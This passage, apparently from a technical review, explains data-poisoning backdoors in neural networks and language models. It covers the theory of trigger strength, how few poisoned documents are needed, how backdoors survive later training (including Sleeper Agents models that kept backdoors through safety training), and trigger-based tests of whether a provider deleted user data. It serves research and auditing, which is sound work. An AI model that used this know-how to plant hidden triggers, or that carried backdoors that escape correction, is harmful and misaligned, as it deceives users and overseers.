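With 5% poisoning, the larger network gave the planted answer much more often, and longer training also raised the rate. These differences were much smaller with 15% poisoning. The learning slope was less informative for these networks because the rescaling maps all steep curves to values close to 1. For ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, the estimate closest to q = 0 was 0.9955 at both poison fractions, although the trigger success rate more than doubled between them.

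These results mean that a weak response to a test trigger has more than one possible cause. The company may not have used the marked data, or it may have used the data to train a small or heavily regularised model that did not learn the trigger well.

### A model simple enough to solve

These experiments show the direction of each factor's effect, but they don't give a formula for how strong a trigger must be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derived one for a single artificial neuron.

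In their model, an input x is a list of numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Ordinary inputs from the source class have the label +1 and scatter around a centre μ. Those from the target class have the label −1 and scatter around −μ. The scatter is Gaussian, the usual bell-shaped noise, and has the same shape in both classes. The planter takes a fraction π of the source class, moves each input a distance α in a direction v, and changes its label to −1. The symbol π is therefore a poison fraction and not 3.14. It is also a fraction of one class, so the poison fraction for the whole training set is π/2. The result is three clusters:

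| Cluster | Share of the training data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source inputs | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
| Ordinary target inputs | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Planted examples | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

The neuron computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and predicts the source class if the result is positive and the target class if it is negative. The parts w·x and c make up an ordinary linear classifier. The middle part measures how far the input lies along a direction u, squares that distance and multiplies it by β/2. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average of (f(x) − y)².

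S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise. T, which here is a number and not a trigger function, converts the trigger's strength into the same units, so the trigger moves an input by αT standard deviations. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Without planted examples, the neuron's accuracy is Φ(S), or 93.3% when S = 1.5.

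Seddik and Seddik's main results are for a hidden trigger, one whose direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes once the shape of the noise is taken into account. Adding such a trigger to an input does not change how a neuron trained on clean data classifies the input. For S = 1.5, the neuron puts 6.7% of source inputs in the target class, with or without the trigger.

#### How the planted examples switch on a detector

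Without planted examples, training sets β to exactly zero, because the squared term has the same distribution in both ordinary classes and so doesn't help separate them.

The planted examples change this if u overlaps with the trigger's direction. They lie far out along u, so their squared term is large, and they all have the label −1. Training can therefore reduce the error by making β negative. When u points along the trigger, after the same adjustment for noise, and π is small,

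β ≈ −π × (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)) × α²T²

A negative β lowers f(x) for any input that lies far along u, which pushes the prediction towards the target class. The neuron now detects the trigger, which it did not do before the poisoning.

Clean accuracy barely changes. The planted examples shift the neuron's parameters by an amount proportional to π, which makes it slightly less accurate on the source class and slightly more accurate on the target class. To first order, these two changes are equal in size, so they cancel in the average and leave a change of order π². With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points on the source class and rises by about the same amount on the target class. A customer who checked each class separately could in principle detect these shifts, but would need a very large test set.

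#### Two laws for the strength of the trigger

Suppose first that u is frozen, meaning that someone picked it at random and training does not change it. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction hardly overlaps with the trigger, so β stays close to zero and the neuron is in effect a linear classifier. The required strength then follows in three steps:

1. The planted examples link the direction v to the label −1. Their share of the data is proportional to π and their displacement is α, so training gives w a component against v proportional to πα.
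2. A triggered test input lies a distance α along v, so this component lowers f(x) by an amount proportional to α × πα = πα².
3. To reach a given success rate, this drop must have a certain size. If π gets smaller, α must grow so that πα² stays the same, and therefore α ∝ π^(−1/2).

Now suppose that training can adapt u, so that it points along the trigger:

1. The squared term is about α²T² on planted examples, so training gives β a size proportional to πα².
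2. On a triggered test input, the detector multiplies β by another factor proportional to α², which lowers f(x) by an amount proportional to πα⁴.
3. Keeping πα⁴ the same requires only α ∝ π^(−1/4).

These steps leave out a saturation effect, since the push cannot grow forever. As π approaches zero, the exact results are

- frozen features: trigger success rate = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × e/(e + 2)), where e = πα²T²
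- learned features: trigger success rate = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × r/(r + 4)), where r = πα⁴T⁴

Both formulas have the same maximum, Φ((1 + S²)/S), because random noise along the line between the classes makes the backdoor fail on some triggered inputs, however strong the trigger is. For S = 1.5 the maximum is 98.5%. Learning features makes this limit easier to approach but does not raise it.

#### A worked example

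Let S = 1.5 and T = 1, and suppose the planter wants a trigger success rate of 90%. Since Φ(1.28) = 0.9, the expression inside Φ must equal 1.28. The factor (1 + 2S²)/S is 5.5/1.5 = 3.67, so the fraction it multiplies must be (1.28 + 1.5)/3.67 = 0.759. Solving e/(e + 2) = 0.759 gives e = 6.29, and solving r/(r + 4) = 0.759 gives r = 12.57. The required strengths are α = (6.29/π)^(1/2) with frozen features and α = (12.57/π)^(1/4) with learned ones.

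| Poison fraction π | Strength with frozen features | Strength with learned features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 | 13 |

When the planter uses a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong with frozen features, but only about three times as strong with learned ones. Someone judging the risk from a linear model would therefore overestimate how conspicuous a rare trigger has to be. Even so, a strength of 6 is large for this model, because it moves an input twice the distance between the two class centres.

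The formulas are exact only in the limit of very small π. Seddik and Seddik also give a formula for any π. For learned features, it gives a success rate of about 80% at π = 0.01 and strength α = 6. Reaching 90% takes a strength of nearly 8, so the advantage over frozen features is closer to threefold than fourfold. At π = 0.0001, the simpler formula is accurate to about one percentage point.

#### How well the theory matches data

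Seddik and Seddik compared these predictions with models trained on simulated data and on data based on three pairs of image classes: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For values of π from 0.01 to 0.36, they searched for the trigger strengths that gave success rates of 60% and 90%. On all the datasets, the required strength scaled roughly as π^(−1/4) with learned features and π^(−1/2) with frozen ones. On the MNIST data, with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the success rate was 97% with learned features and 15% with frozen ones.

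For each pair, Seddik and Seddik measured the average image of each class and how the pixels varied together. They then drew 10,000 artificial training points from a Gaussian distribution with those properties, instead of using the images themselves. This checks the algebra with realistic numbers, but not the assumption that image data are Gaussian. The smallest fraction in the search was 1%, so the search did not cover the rare triggers for which the two laws differ most.

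According to the theory, the two kinds of model should have nearly the same clean accuracy, but with the MNIST data they scored 97% and 85%. Whatever caused this difference may also explain part of the large gap in trigger success.

Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network once with frozen features and once with learned ones. With learned features, the network needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction. This suggests that the effect has the same direction beyond a single neuron, though not necessarily the same exponents.

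The theory also assumes that u points along the trigger from the start, but a real network would have to find that direction. Seddik and Seddik therefore trained u together with the other parameters at π = 0.1. The overlap with the ideal direction was 95% of its maximum for a trigger of strength 4 and 64% for one of strength 16. Both success rates were within three percentage points of the best achievable with any direction. Partial overlap may also be enough for rare triggers, because the detector becomes the more efficient route once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 10% when π = 0.0001.

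The remaining simplifications, which are harder to remove, are the use of one neuron instead of millions, only two classes, and effectively unlimited training data. Seddik and Seddik suggest that the π^(−1/4) law may explain the finding that language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, but for a trigger of fixed strength, the law still requires a fixed fraction of the data to be poisoned.

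### Why a backdoor looks like a natural feature

The three-cluster model applies regardless of where the third cluster came from. If natural data contained a group of inputs with the same displacement and label, training would produce the same β and the same detector.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues generalised this argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They showed that without assumptions about the attack or the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a strong natural feature. Seddik and Seddik summarise their view as treating a backdoor as a strong spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the label's meaning.

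Suppose that one photographer took many of the heron pictures in a collection of bird photographs, and that her logo is in the corner of each. A network trained on the collection may learn to classify pictures with the logo as herons. An attacker could have produced the same files by adding the logo to correctly labelled heron pictures. Any method that examines only the data, or only a network trained on them, must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and will either mistake the photographer's logo for a backdoor or miss the attack.

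Wrong labels do not necessarily make a backdoor easier to recognise. A person who sees that a dog labelled "cat" is a mistake is using knowledge of dogs that the training set does not contain. Large datasets also have many honest labelling errors, and some follow a pattern, such as those made by one careless annotator who handled all the pictures from one camera.

Detection is still possible under this argument, but every method works only if its assumption about how backdoors differ from other features holds. The method of Li, Lyu and colleagues assumes that networks learn planted examples unusually fast, which was not true of some BadNets runs in BackdoorBench. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and built a detection method whose mathematical guarantees depend on that assumption. The guarantees would not cover an attack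 with a weaker trigger, or a dataset with a stronger natural feature.

A tester who planted the trigger knows which examples carry it, so they don't have to solve this problem. They only have to avoid patterns, like the photographer's logo, that other people's data may already link to a label.

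## How many planted examples are needed, and how long the effect lasts

After choosing an unusual trigger, a tester has to decide how many examples should carry it. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the training images, which is several thousand. A single user of a photo service, or a single author whose pages end up in a language model's training data, supplies a far smaller share. Later researchers got triggers to work with much smaller shares, and in large language models the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. It is harder to predict how long a trigger will keep working once training moves on to other data.

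### Triggers beyond the corner patch

In 2017, the same year as BadNets, Chen and colleagues published the blended trigger, a faint image mixed into the whole photograph. Wu and colleagues class both as attacks that need control of only the training data. They also tested triggers that spread a regular signal over the whole image, and triggers that differ from one image to the next.

One set of experiments poisoned five different fractions of the training images, from 0.1% to 10%. Without a defence, poisoning a larger fraction usually raised the trigger's success rate. At 1%, the result also depended on which images were poisoned, while at 10% the choice made little difference. Once a blended trigger image was strong enough for the network to learn, stronger versions of it usually worked better at test time.

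Results are similar for newer kinds of model. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a poison fraction of 1% gave a robot-control model a trigger success rate of 86.4%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about images. Some of its image triggers did poorly at 1%, but those triggers all worked reliably at about 5%.

### Why correct labels make a trigger harder to learn

In clean-label planting, the yellow square goes only on photographs of cats. In the simple cat-and-dog classifier, each of these raises the square's weight by y − p, the gap between its label (1 for "cat") and the predicted probability of a cat. Once the classifier has learned something about both animals, p might be 0.95 for a real cat with a square, so the photograph raises the weight by only 0.05. For a dog with a square and the label "cat", p might be 0.05, which raises the weight by 0.95, or 19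 times as much.

As the classifier gets better at recognising cats, the push from the correctly labelled photographs shrinks towards zero, so the square's weight may stop growing long before it could outweigh the features of a dog. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model can fit such images from their natural features and ignore the trigger. They explain that the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues (2019) weakens the natural features of the planted images, which makes the trigger the more useful clue.

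This clean-label attack still needs a visible trigger. When Wu and colleagues tested it, the trigger success rate dropped significantly once they set the trigger's visibility below 0.2 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

### A nearly constant number of documents

The strongest evidence on how many planted examples are needed comes from language models. Triggers for these models are usually words or symbols, though researchers have also used punctuation, sentence structure, writing style and mentions of future events. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text.

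Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. Versions of the two smallest sizes were also trained on half or twice as many tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

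The planted effect was harmless: the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and judged that a rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 for every model size when 250 documents had been planted, but the attack failed with 100.

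Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The effect was about the same in both, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

Training adds up many updates, and those from documents without the trigger barely change the model's response to it. This may explain why the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. If a model reads each document once, doubling the ordinary text doubles the number of updates but leaves the number that involve the trigger unchanged. The share does matter in Seddik and Seddik's π^(−1/4) law, perhaps because their neuron trains until its error can fall no further.

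An experiment that used less compute supports the idea that the number of updates matters. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through, and added planted examples with a trigger that makes it switch from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of planted examples, runs had similar success rates, whatever the fraction. However, when each batch held more planted examples, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates that contain planted examples, so putting many into one update wastes some of them.

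In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples needed barely depended on the size of the dataset. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, success passed 80% between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The step size made a much bigger difference. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a different planted behaviour, the curve they fitted to the results puts 80% success at about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could also fit, but any reasonable curve through these data would be nearly flat.

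### The number differs between tasks and models

The number of planted examples needed stays nearly constant as the amount of ordinary data changes, but it depends on what the model has to learn. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 planted examples were enough to make fine-tuned models reply "Sure" after a trigger, for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found, across 161 fine-tuning runs, that success depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the data. However, none of their models reached 90% success with fewer than 750 planted examples. Near that threshold, success ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

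Some models barely learn a given trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports a trigger for misclassification that worked almost every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and also worked well in models with 7, 12 and 70 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B it worked only 2% to 15% of the time. The same model was the most easily affected by a different planted behaviour, so it was not more resistant in general.

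The figure of 250 documents also comes from models that had only been pretrained. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more demanding behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer issues one fixed command after the trigger. They then gave the models the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They ran every test request 32 times on each model and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. With 250 planted documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, across three model sizes.

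Larger numbers of poisoned documents gave erratic results. For one trigger, 50,000 documents led to success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each figure comes from a single run, and with more poisoned documents the same trigger's success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs of the largest model. The 0.8% figure may therefore reflect chance variation rather than dilution by the larger amount of ordinary text that model was trained on. Hu and colleagues' experiment shows that 250 documents are not always enough, but it does not show that the poisoned share of the training data matters.

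### Ordinary examples can strengthen a trigger

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding more ordinary data strengthened the response to a trigger. We would not expect this if ordinary data had little effect on that response, because adding more should then weaken it slightly at most.

In one experiment, a small network already trained to read handwritten digits was fine-tuned on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The fine-tuning data included no images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Afterwards, the network read nearly every 0 to 4 with the patch as a 7, but it read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 with the patch as a 7 only 9.8% of the time.

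Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the trigger patch then raised the rate for 5, 6, 8 and 9 to 60.5%, although the number of planted images stayed the same. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the amount of extra data alone does not explain the rise.

This probably happened because, in the first mixture, the rule "digits from 0 to 4 are 7s" fitted the planted images as well as "digits with the patch are 7s". The unmarked digits ruled out the first rule and left the patch as the only good clue. Gu and colleagues kept the original of every digit they copied and altered, so their data included this contrast, though they didn't remark on it.

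Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, the copy never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. No list contained any German words. The effect relies on the ability of models to pick up traits from the output of a model that was initially identical to them.

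To show how contrast might produce this, they use a regression with two features, the task (writing number lists) and the trigger (the name). The expected strength of the trait after the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of planted examples and n_c the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for the pull back towards the original model. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which give these values:

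| Planted examples | Clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

Clean data shrink the last term in the formula but do not change c/n_p, so a minimum number of planted examples is still needed (about 500 in the German experiment). Unrelated clean data (q = 0) don't help. The formula cannot explain why one of the two language models tested learned the trait from 50,000 planted lists with no clean data.

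A dataset owner who puts a trigger on every record could end up with a weak test, because the model may connect the planted answer with the records' subject or format instead of the trigger. Leaving some similar records unmarked helps the model connect the answer with the trigger.

### What later training does to a trigger

Training a deep network on new data can weaken its response to the trigger, even if no one is trying to remove it. The neurons that detect the trigger share weights with the rest of the network, and the new training changes those weights. The BadNets experiment with Swedish signs was an extreme case, since the victim replaced the last layers entirely. The trigger wouldn't weaken this way in the linear cat-and-dog classifier, because photographs without a square don't change the square's weight.

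Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. Triggers planted with more examples lasted better up to a point, but at the highest poison fractions the success rate after fine-tuning dropped sharply. To find out why, they examined a clean-label attack. With 5% planted examples, the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so it had little left to learn from them and its neurons' activity changed little. With 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning then changed the activity much more and weakened the backdoor significantly. How much a backdoor fades seems to depend on how much the new data changes the network, which a tester can't control.

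Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text and measured how often the German trigger still worked. Its success rate declined slowly. In one case the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. They compared three ways of distributing the planted examples. All three triggers started with a success rate near 100%, but they faded at different speeds, and one that fell faster at first later had a higher success rate than one that had fallen more slowly. The success rate right after planting is thus a poor guide to how long a trigger will last.

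When Souly and colleagues placed all the planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many planted ones the model had seen. Training that contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster. For a GPT-3.5-turbo model that answered in German after a trigger, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers substantially reduced the effect, even when none of them contained the trigger. Testers therefore have a reason to choose a target answer that later training is unlikely to correct.

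Earlier evidence on whether backdoors last was mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned two backdoors into one of Anthropic's Claude models to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models. The researchers planted the backdoors after pretraining, so their results don't show what happens to a trigger learned from web text.

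Recent experiments give rates before and after later training on clean data, in per cent:

| Source and trigger | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 1,000 steps | 86.4 | 77.4 |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 5,000 steps | 86.4 | 73.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary text | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.2 | 92.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary text | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 92.7 |
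| Hu and colleagues, rare symbols | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Hu and colleagues, rare symbols | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 13.1 | 10.5 |

Over 5,000 training steps, the robot-control model's trigger success rate fell by 13 percentage points, but the trigger still worked nearly three times out of four. The training also reduced the model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 95.2% to 90.2%.

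The rows for Hu and colleagues are averages over three runs of their largest model, with planted documents making up 0.1% of the pretraining text. Success increased during fine-tuning even though that stage contained no planted data. The model had probably learned the association earlier but rarely showed it, because the test used a conversation format that it learned only in fine-tuning. The two later stages, training on comparisons between answers and then on rewards for completed tasks, changed the success rate little. Success here means that at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command. For single attempts, the success rate with the ordinary-text trigger rose from 3.8% after pretraining to 48.7% after fine-tuning and 50.9% at the end.

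*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Much of the trigger success that remained after clean fine-tuning also survived reinforcement learning on clean tasks. How long a backdoor lasts may also depend on whether the later training resembles the task used to plant it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests both cases with clean fine-tuning, first on the film-review task that carried the trigger and then on programming and mathematics.

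### Telling fading from deletion

Suppose a user's trigger works on 86 of 100 test images before the user asks a company to delete the data, and on 73 of 100 some months later. Clean fine-tuning alone lowered the robot-control model's success rate by the same amount. After enough further training, the rate could drop to that of a model that had never seen the data, and the user could not tell whether the company had deleted the data or only kept training the model.

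To distinguish deletion from fading during later training, a tester can plant two sets of examples with different triggers and ask the company to delete only one. If the company retrains without that set, its trigger should stop working while the other keeps working. If both weaken together, later training is the more likely cause. Souly and colleagues' triggers faded at different speeds, so the two sets should have similar numbers of examples and triggers of similar strength, and several pairs would be safer than one.

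The homeopathic experiments suggest another way to misread the result. If a company retrained without a user's unmarked photographs but kept the marked ones, the model would no longer train on the contrast between them. It might then respond less to the trigger, even though every planted example was still in the training set.

If a model trained on the data doesn't learn the trigger, the data will look unused. The user can try the same planting on their own model, but the company may train with a different step size or amount of similar clean data. When the number of planted examples is close to the minimum needed, even the random seed can determine whether the model learns the trigger. The result also depends on when the model is tested. With one attempt per request, Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the planted command less than 4% of the time straight after pretraining and about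 half the time after fine-tuning.

A strong response doesn't have this problem. The models Hu and colleagues trained without planted documents never produced the planted command, with or without the trigger.

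## Testing whether a provider deleted a user's data

A user who asks a company to erase their data usually can't tell whether the company's model has changed. In 2020, Sommer and colleagues proposed a test based on planted triggers, which they extended in *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022). The test covers only the model that the company offers to the public. The company could retrain that model without a user's photographs and still keep copies elsewhere.

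### How a user runs the test

Each user who wants to check the company goes through five steps:

1. Pick a trigger and a target label at random, and keep both secret. For images, the trigger is four pixels set to a fixed value. For news articles, it is four random words that replace the words at four chosen positions near the end.
2. Add the trigger to some of your own examples, change their labels to the target label, and upload them with the rest of your data.
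3. Once the company has trained its model, send it triggered examples that were not in the upload, and check that it usually gives the target label.
4. Ask the company to delete everything you uploaded.
5. When the company says it has done so, send n new triggered examples and count the hits, meaning the answers that match the target label.

Users don't need to coordinate, and the company doesn't need to do anything beyond its normal service. Users only need to see the predicted label, not the probabilities. Sommer and colleagues suggest that a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission could recruit volunteers and give them software to check a face-recognition company this way. An honest company could also run the test on itself to look for bugs in its deletion process.

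### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

The number of hits varies by chance, so the user needs a rule for deciding how many are too many. Sommer and colleagues treat this as a standard hypothesis test:

- H₀, the null hypothesis: the company deleted the data. Each triggered query is a hit with probability q.
- H₁, the alternative: the company still uses the data. Each triggered query is a hit with probability p, which should be much larger than q.

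The user accuses the company if the number of hits reaches a threshold. The false positive rate, α, is the probability of accusing the company if it deleted the data, and the miss rate, β, is the probability of not accusing it if it kept the data.

Suppose that q = 0.1, p = 0.8 and the user sends five queries. If the user accuses at three or more hits, the probability of a false accusation is the chance of getting three, four or five hits from a model that deleted the data:

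10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The probability of a miss is the chance of getting zero, one or two hits from a model that still uses the data:

0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ = 0.0579

With the same five queries, a lower threshold gives more false accusations and a higher one gives more misses:

| Accuse at | False accusations | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more hits | 8.1% | 0.7% |
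| 3 or more hits | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 or more hits | 0.05% | 26.3% |

The theorem in *Athena* turns this into a general recipe. The user first decides what rate of false accusations is acceptable, then sets the lowest threshold that respects this limit, and finally works out how often a company that kept the data would stay below it. In symbols, the threshold k* is the smallest k for which

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n−j) ≤ α

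and the probability of a miss is

β = Σ (from j = 0 to k* − 1) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n queries are hits. Both sums come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

The formula printed in the paper sets the threshold one hit lower than the version above. In the five-query example with a 1% limit, the user would then accuse the provider at two hits, which gives a false accusation rate of 8.1%. The paper's reported results match the version above, which stays within the limit.

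Sommer and colleagues use "deletion confidence" for 1 − β, which is the probability of catching a company that didn't delete the data, not the probability that a company did. The reliability of an accusation also depends on how common it is for companies to ignore deletion requests. If one company in a hundred ignored them, nearly half of the accusations from the five-query test with a threshold of three would be false, even though the test wrongly accuses fewer than 1% of companies that did delete the data.

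This is a reason to choose a much smaller α, and more queries make that affordable. The next table keeps q = 0.1 and p = 0.8 but limits false accusations to 0.1%:

| Queries | Accuse at | False accusations | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 or more hits | 0.05% | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 6 or more hits | 0.01% | 1 in 30 |
| 20 | 8 or more hits | 0.04% | 1 in 66,000 |
| 30 | 10 or more hits | 0.05% | 1 in 220 million |

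With 30 queries, the average number of hits is three if the company deleted the data and 24 if it did not. A threshold of ten hits is far from both averages.

### Estimating p and q

The user doesn't know p and q exactly, but step 3 gives an estimate of p. If that estimate is close to the rate expected from guessing, either the model did not learn the trigger or the company did not train on the data, and there is no point in running the deletion test. The user can estimate q by measuring the baseline rate with a trigger the model has never seen.

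Estimates of p and q from a few queries can be well off. Sommer and colleagues point out that a user can allow for this by assuming a lower p and a higher q than measured, because the real test can then only be better than calculated. Suppose the user's own trigger gives 28 hits in 30 queries and an unused trigger gives three. The measured rates are p = 93% and q = 10%, but the 95% confidence limits for each also allow a p of about 80% and a q of about 24%. With these cautious values, the threshold that limits false accusations to 0.1% rises from ten hits to 16, and the probability of a miss is about 1 in 4,300. Thirty queries are still enough in this case, but the margin is much smaller than it would be at the measured rates.

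### How well the test worked

The 2020 evaluation used two datasets of handwritten digits, two of photographs, and one of news articles. The 2022 version added a sixth, of newsgroup messages. The researchers divided each dataset among simulated users, whose number ranged from 100 to 3,383. In the main experiments, 5% of the users took part in the test, and each marked half of their data.

With CIFAR-10, there were 500 users with 120 images each. The training set had 38,400 images, and each participating user contributed 96 of them, 48 with the trigger. A single user's trigger was therefore in about 0.13% of the training images, compared with at least 10% in Gu and colleagues' digit experiments.

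Measuring q properly would have required retraining the network once for every user who asked for deletion, which was too much computation. Instead, the researchers excluded 20% of the users from training to stand in for users whose data the company had deleted. They measured q by trying these users' triggers on the trained network, and p by trying the other users' triggers on held-out images. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, they trained on every user's data and simulated deletion by testing newly generated triggers.

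The value of q is for a network trained without the user's data, which is what full retraining should produce. The experiments did not involve deleting data from a trained model. Sommer and colleagues suggest using the same test to measure unlearning methods that need less computation than retraining, but their results don't show how those methods would perform.

The results for 30 queries and a limit of 0.1% on false accusations were as follows:

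| Dataset | Classes | p | q | Calculated probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (digits) | 10 | 95.6% | 11.0% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² |
| FEMNIST (digits, grouped by writer) | 10 | 99.98% | 8.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 93.9% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| AG News (articles) | 4 | 95.6% | 26.5% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
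| 20News (messages) | 20 | 75.4% | 4.5% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In every case, q is close to what random guessing would give, such as 25% for four classes. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 it was 91.0% without triggers and 90.5% with them. The test still worked when more users took part, up to all of them, although on EMNIST this caused more clashes between users' triggers.

For comparison, a check based on membership inference failed to detect undeleted data 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, with the same number of queries and the same limit on false accusations. Membership inference looks for signs that a model was trained on particular examples, without altering them first.

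#### When the company defends against backdoors

A company may run a backdoor defence for ordinary security reasons, or because it wants to avoid detection. The 2020 evaluation included one such defence, Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained network for likely triggers and then fine-tunes the network to answer correctly when they appear. The 2022 version added two other published defences. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

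| Defence | Clean accuracy | p | q | Calculated probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.9% | 75.9% | 11.0% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 88.7% | 74.9% | 9.6% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SPECTRE | 90.2% | 59.4% | 7.3% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

After Neural Cleanse, a company that kept the data would still produce about 23 hits in 30 queries, above the threshold of ten. The calculated probability of a miss is about 1.4 in 10 million. Neural Cleanse had a larger effect on the EMNIST network, where p fell to 66.6%, and a smaller one on ImageNet, where it fell to 85.2%. The researchers could not apply it to the news articles because its search relies on changing inputs gradually, which can't be done with words.

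These defences try to remove backdoors in general, so their success against this test is weak evidence of how a company that sets out to beat it would do. Xue and colleagues conclude that a dishonest provider can pass output-based checks without unlearning anything. *Athena*'s figures are therefore most informative about companies that neglect deletion requests or carry them out incorrectly.

### What the test assumes

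#### Every user is like the average user

Probabilities like 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ should not be taken literally because they use the average p and q, and some users' triggers work much better than others'. When Sommer and colleagues allowed for these differences, a single CIFAR-10 user with 30 queries had a 3.8% chance of failing to detect that a company had kept the data. For AG News, the chance was 8.1%.

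Users can reduce this error by pooling their results. The probability of a miss fell to 0.1% with two CIFAR-10 users and to below 0.001% with three. With three AG News users, it was 0.04%.

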